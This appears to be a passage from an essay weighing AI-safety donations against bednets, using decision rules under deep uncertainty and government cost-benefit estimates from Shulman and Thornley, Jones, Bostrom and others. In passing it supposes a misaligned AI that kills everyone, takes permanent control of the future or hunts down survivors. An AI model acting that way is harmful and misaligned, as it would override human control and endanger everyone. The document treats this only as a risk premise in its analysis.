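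Lottery 2 seems better, because each person has the same chance of being a banker as in Lottery 1 and otherwise becomes a better-paid artist. But Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces either two artists or two bankers. If the two lives are incomparable, neither of those pairs is better than one of each, so it is hard to explain how Lottery 2 could be better.

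That question is based on negative dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. Someone who accepts this principle and thinks that giving everyone better prospects is an improvement must deny that the two lives are incomparable.

Tarsney and colleagues then extend the argument from outcomes to lotteries. They replace each possible result of a lottery with an equally good one that involves different people, and then move all those people's lives into one possible state of the world. Nobody's prospects change, so the new lottery is as good as the old one. Two lotteries can then be compared by comparing two outcomes. If all outcomes are comparable, so are all lotteries with finitely many results and known probabilities that are rational numbers. This also challenges Tarsney's permissivism,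 if permissivism means that neither of two gambles with known odds has to be better than the other.

The argument doesn't directly refute maximality, because its lotteries all have known probabilities. A donor can rank every outcome by the number of lives it contains and still be unable to rank two options because the probabilities are unknown.

A similar conflict does arise, however. Ellsberg's urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, so a bet that pays $100 on red could be worth anything from nothing to $100, and so could a bet on black. If the set of probability functions is wide enough, maximality ranks neither bet above a sure $49. But if a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains, so the gamble is worth $50 on every function in the set. Maximality therefore ranks the gamble above $49, although it ranks neither of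 the bets the coin could select above $49.

A defender of sets can say that a bet isn't a final outcome, so negative dominance doesn't apply to it. They can also adopt a weaker principle that Tarsney and colleagues suggest for people who keep incomplete rankings. It requires that, however the gaps in the ranking are filled, some result of the better lottery beats some result of the other, though not necessarily the same result each time. The coin toss passes an equivalent test, because on every probability function at least one colour has a 50% chance or better. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, keeps both incomplete preferences and negative dominance, and instead weakens the usual rules for combining lotteries.

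### Other rules for sets

Maximality can also permit a series of choices that forgoes a guaranteed gain. In an example by Adam Elga, someone is offered two bets in quick succession. One pays $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does, and the other pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the person's probabilities for rain range from 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value on some of those probabilities. Maximality therefore seems to permit refusing each bet, even if the person knows in advance that both will be offered.

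Worst-case expectation ranks options by their lowest expected value on any probability function in the range. A person who follows this rule and plans ahead takes both bets. In the mixed range, the rule selects bednets, because the worst estimate for AI safety is a loss of at least 100 million lives. Mogensen objects that the rule requires people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. No benefit at the optimistic end of the range, however large, can change the ranking.

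A stricter rule permits an option only if it is best on at least one function. With two options, this rule gives the same results as maximality, but with a third the two rules can disagree. Suppose a donor's set contains only the two ends of the mixed range, and the donor could also split the money between AI safety and bednets. The stricter rule forbids splitting, because AI safety does better on one function and bednets do better on the other. Maximality permits it, because no alternative beats it on both. Mogensen sees this as a drawback of maximality, but he notes that the stricter rule forbids a common form of ambiguity aversion that maximality allows.

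Greaves considers an even stricter rule, which forbids an option if any probability function in the range favours an alternative. When some functions favour AI safety and others favour bednets, that rule forbids both, so the donor can't avoid doing something wrong.

Minimax regret compares how much worse each option could turn out than the alternative. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake in the mixed range, AI safety could turn out worse than bednets by about 100 million lives, while bednets could turn out worse than AI safety by nearly a billion. The rule therefore selects AI safety. If the possible harm were as large as the possible benefit, it would select bednets.

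Mogensen and Thorstad have examined robust satisficing, a rule that policy analysts use when they can't agree on probabilities. It favours options that do well enough on as many probability functions as possible, so the choice can depend on what counts as well enough. In the mixed range, if the standard is saving 100,000 lives, bednets meet it on every function and AI safety doesn't. If the standard is a million lives, bednets fail on every function, while AI safety meets it on any function where it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100 million, when 10¹⁴ lives are at stake.

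The table assumes that bednets save 250,000 lives on every function.

| Rule | Helpful range, 10¹⁴ lives | Helpful range, 10¹⁸ lives | Mixed range, 10¹⁴ lives or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | AI safety | Either |
| Best on at least one function | Either | AI safety | Either |
| Worst-case expectation | Bednets | AI safety | Bednets |
| Best on every function | Neither | AI safety | Neither |
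| Minimax regret | AI safety | AI safety | AI safety |
| Robust satisficing, 100,000 lives | Either | Either | Bednets |
| Robust satisficing, 1 million lives | AI safety | AI safety | AI safety |

A donor who responds to deep uncertainty by adopting a set of probabilities therefore also needs a rule for using the set. In the mixed range, the available rules between them support every possible verdict.

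### Choosing when maximality permits both

A donor has to do something with the money, but DiGiovanni argues that the choice need not reveal a best guess about which option has better total consequences. The donor can be undecided about that and still have other reasons to choose one of the options.

Those reasons might include a duty to help people who are suffering now, or to stop an ongoing wrong such as factory farming. A constraint against causing harm may also matter more when there is no clear prospect of an enormous benefit. In the benchmark comparison, such reasons seem to favour bednets over AI safety, because the usual reason for funding AI safety is its effect on the distant future, which the donor can't assess.

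A donor could instead set aside every effect whose direction is unclear and compare the rest. That would leave the 250,000 lives that bednets save and, apparently, no effects of safety work. But the result depends on how the donor divides up the effects. The overall effect of safety work on the risk may be unclear, even though its contribution to safer systems is clearly good and its contribution to a race is clearly bad. If these count as two effects, both have clear directions, and the donor has to weigh them against each other.

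Splitting the money doesn't settle the choice either. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake in the mixed range, giving half to each option produces anything from a loss of about 50 million lives to a gain of about 500 million. The extremes are closer together, but the split is still better than spending everything on bednets under some probability functions and worse under others.

More research may help, but only if it can show whether the spending raises or lowers the risk. Suppose a study shows that $1 billion could raise the risk by at most 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the increase the donor had feared. Maximality still permits both options if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. According to the essay, research can also do harm, for example by taking money from better projects or by turning people at AI companies against safety work.

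A donor may do better to choose a different safety project than to study the original one. Suppose another project is certain to cut the risk by at least 1 in a billion, but can cut it by at most 1 in a million, a tenth of the best estimate in the mixed range. If 10¹⁸ lives are at stake and bednets don't affect the risk, the project saves at least a billion lives in expectation on every probability function. Maximality then requires the donor to choose it over bednets.

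## Making the case without counting astronomical numbers of future lives

The disputes about decision rules arise largely because the argument multiplies a small probability by a vast future population. If a donor counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the stake is below the break-even figure of 25 billion. In the benchmark comparison, bednets would save 250,000 lives in expectation, and work to prevent an AI catastrophe would save 80,000.

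This result depends on the cautious 0.1% risk that Greaves and MacAskill assume. The table shows how many present lives $1 billion would save at higher risks and with different guesses about how much of the risk the money averts.

| Chance of catastrophe | Money averts 1% of the risk | Money averts 0.1% of it | Money averts 0.01% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 1% | 800,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
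| 5% | 4 million | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 8 million | 800,000 | 80,000 |

If $1 billion averts 1% of the risk, spending on AI safety saves more people now alive than spending on bednets once the risk exceeds about 0.3%, which is well below the 5% median in surveys of AI researchers. If $1 billion averts only 0.01% of the risk, bednets save more even at a risk of 10%. If averting 1% of the risk costs $250 billion, as in the biosecurity estimate, the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to exceed 78% for AI safety to save more.

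Two details make the comparison less favorable to AI safety. Bednets mostly save young children, who may have 70 years ahead of them, while the average person alive today has about 40. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the 0.3% threshold to about 0.55%. The table also assumes that the catastrophe comes soon and kills everyone. By 2090 most of today's adults will have died anyway, and a takeover that left people alive but powerless would harm them less than killing them would.

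### What a government would pay

Governments ask whether a safety programme is worth more to their citizens than it costs, and rarely compare it with bednets. US agencies already apply this test, called cost-benefit analysis, to road safety and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people.

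The test needs a dollar value for preventing a death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's figures for 2021 range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates mainly from Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combining these gives about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

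Their proposed programme includes vaccine development, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, of which AI would take at most $10 billion, and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

- A cut of 0.1 points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
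- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test even if nobody else is counted. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

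The argument is again weakest in its estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the decade's risk, and 0.5 points is more than a quarter. Shulman and Thornley defend the lower figure by imagining many worlds like ours and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On their most cautious inputs, the programme is not worth its cost to present Americans if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.08 points.

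The pandemic measures have firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost. Nobody can use past disasters to make the same calculation for AI.

Still, if the $1 billion in the benchmark comparison achieved its cut within the decade, it would save about 1,800 Americans in expectation, a benefit worth $6.5 billion on the cautious inputs. The same money spent on bednets would save several times as many people as the AI work would save worldwide. The AI work passes the government's test anyway because the US government will pay $7 million to save an American, while a bednet charity can save a child for about $4,000. AI safety work can therefore be a good use of taxes even if it isn't the best use of a donation.

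### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. He had earlier modeled how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. Here he takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of its income a society should give up to make AI safer.

In the main version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. A full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable half, and further spending achieves less and less. A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and future generations are given no weight.

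| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times article, puts global spending on AI's existential risk in 2024 at a little over $100 million.

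These shares seem too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life.

The likely source of the problem shows up in his condition for spending nothing. In the March 2025 version, the best budget is zero if this product is below 1:

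share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes × number of years × value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP

In the main version this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The 10 is there because ten years of spending reduce the risk more than one year does, but ten years also cost ten times as much. Jones appears to weigh only one year's cost against the value of life. If the cost covers all ten years, the 10 cancels and the product is 0.3.

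With that change, the optimal spending in the model is zero at a risk of 1%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and the optimal share of GDP is 8.3% at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Jones's conclusion can therefore still hold for someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone within a decade, but not for someone who accepts his cautious figure of 1%.

His assumption about effectiveness is also far more pessimistic than Greaves and MacAskill's. In the main version, the first $1 billion cuts the risk by about 1 in 9 million, which saves about 900 people worldwide. If it instead removed one hundredth of the same 1% risk, it would save 800,000 people, including 34,000 Americans at about $29,000 each. In that case, a government should clearly spend the first $1 billion, whatever it decided about the next $300 billion.

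Later work hasn't settled this. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building more capable systems. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, and moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts it to 14%. Customers lose about two months' worth of services. That is far more risk reduction for a given sacrifice than Jones assumes, but Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk, so they aren't evidence of which assumption is closer to the truth.

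### Whether ordinary prices apply to extinction

Both cost-benefit calculations treat extinction as exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that societies value extinction this way and compares Jones's figures with spending on asteroid defence. By her rough estimate, the United States paid about $3 billion to lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the value Jones's method implies.

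This is better evidence of what governments do than of what safety is worth. A family that buys a $20 smoke alarm hasn't shown that it would refuse to pay $200. Chevalier herself suggests that the public may find such small risks hard to judge. She also points out that safer AI would protect every country, so each has a reason to let others pay.

The price put on a life may also depend on how small the risk is. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Richard Posner conjectured that when a risk becomes minuscule, people's willingness to pay to avoid it falls faster than its probability. He used $50,000 per life for the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the planet. At that price, Shulman and Thornley's programme would be worth only about $9 billion. But there is little reason to use Posner's discount here, because the programme would lower each American's risk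 of death by about 1 in 1,800, a larger change than the 1 in 10,000 that economists often ask about.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives reasons to adjust the price both up and down. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but they can't make up for extinction that way, so ordinary prices may be too low. But people who expect extinction have a reason to consume now instead of investing in a future they may not see, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction.

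*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects to a different assumption, that a misaligned AI will harm people at all, and says work like Jones's ignores the AI's own incentives. If a misaligned AI would have reasons to keep people alive, the case based on present lives weakens, but the longtermist case might not, because such an AI could still permanently control the future.

### What longtermism would add

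Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments only for the policy that cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. Such a government might pay researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies.

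They also argue that the more modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it would already fund the best projects and additional ones would achieve less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories halved the chance of it spreading, the total risk would fall by 0.5 percentage points. If early detection then halved the chance of a spreading pathogen causing a catastrophe, the total risk would fall by only another 0.25 points.

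This argument is convincing about the reduction in risk but less so about its value to a longtermist. Suppose the modest policy omits just one measure that would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000. At the bednet price of $4,000 a life, that measure is worth $320 million if only present people count, and $4 trillion if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. By longtermist standards, then, the compromise may give up a great deal. A longtermist can still accept it because voters would reject anything more, or out of respect for voters' preferences, and Shulman and Thornley also give these reasons.

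Shelters show the difference most clearly. A refuge that protected a few thousand people would save hardly anyone now alive, so it would do badly on an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the survivors could rebuild civilisation, a longtermist might consider it one of the best things a government could buy. A refuge would probably be more useful against a pandemic than against a hostile AI that could search for survivors. Preventing nuclear war, by contrast, matters more for present lives than for humanity's survival, since Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the existential risk from one at only 0.1%.

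Shulman and Thornley would let longtermism influence policy through what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists may try to persuade citizens to pay more. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences.

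### Slowing AI down

Spending money on safety appeals to people on both sides, but delaying AI could set them against each other. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only existing people and assumes that AI far more capable than humans could cure ageing. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. On those figures, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%:

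(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually only for months or a few years. He favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose a successful launch would have saved all of them. If only the eight billion people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A longtermist who counts 10¹⁴ lives would accept the same delay for a cut of 1 in 1.6 million, which is more than 10,000 times smaller. Bostrom leaves the longtermist perspective for later work.

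In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and overlooking what existing people want. He thinks most people would refuse to risk everyone's death for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. His objection about existing people's wishes matters even if future people don't count. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people will pay to avoid a risk, while Bostrom's model starts from how many years they might gain, so the two methods can lead to opposite policies for the same eight billion people.

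### Public budgets and private gifts

Counting only present people still relies on expected value, because it means multiplying probabilities by lives. But it brings some of the other rules closer to agreeing with expected value. Suppose the risk is 5% and $1 billion removes 1% of that risk. The money then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is high enough to count under Buffon's threshold. A donor who puts an upper limit, B, on the value of their own effect chooses AI safety if B exceeds 500 million lives, whereas the original comparison required 25 billion.

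Two disagreements remain. Donors who are cautious about their own effect still choose bednets if k is above about 1.4. If their range of probabilities includes some on which the work does more harm than good, maximality still permits either choice.

At the same 5% risk, a single donor's $10,000 gift has a 1 in 200 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. In expectation it saves 40 people alive today, compared with 2.5 if the money went to bednets. But Buffon and Condorcet would ignore a chance that small unless the donor considered what many donors do together. Someone who follows their rule could keep giving to bednets and still support funding AI safety through taxes.
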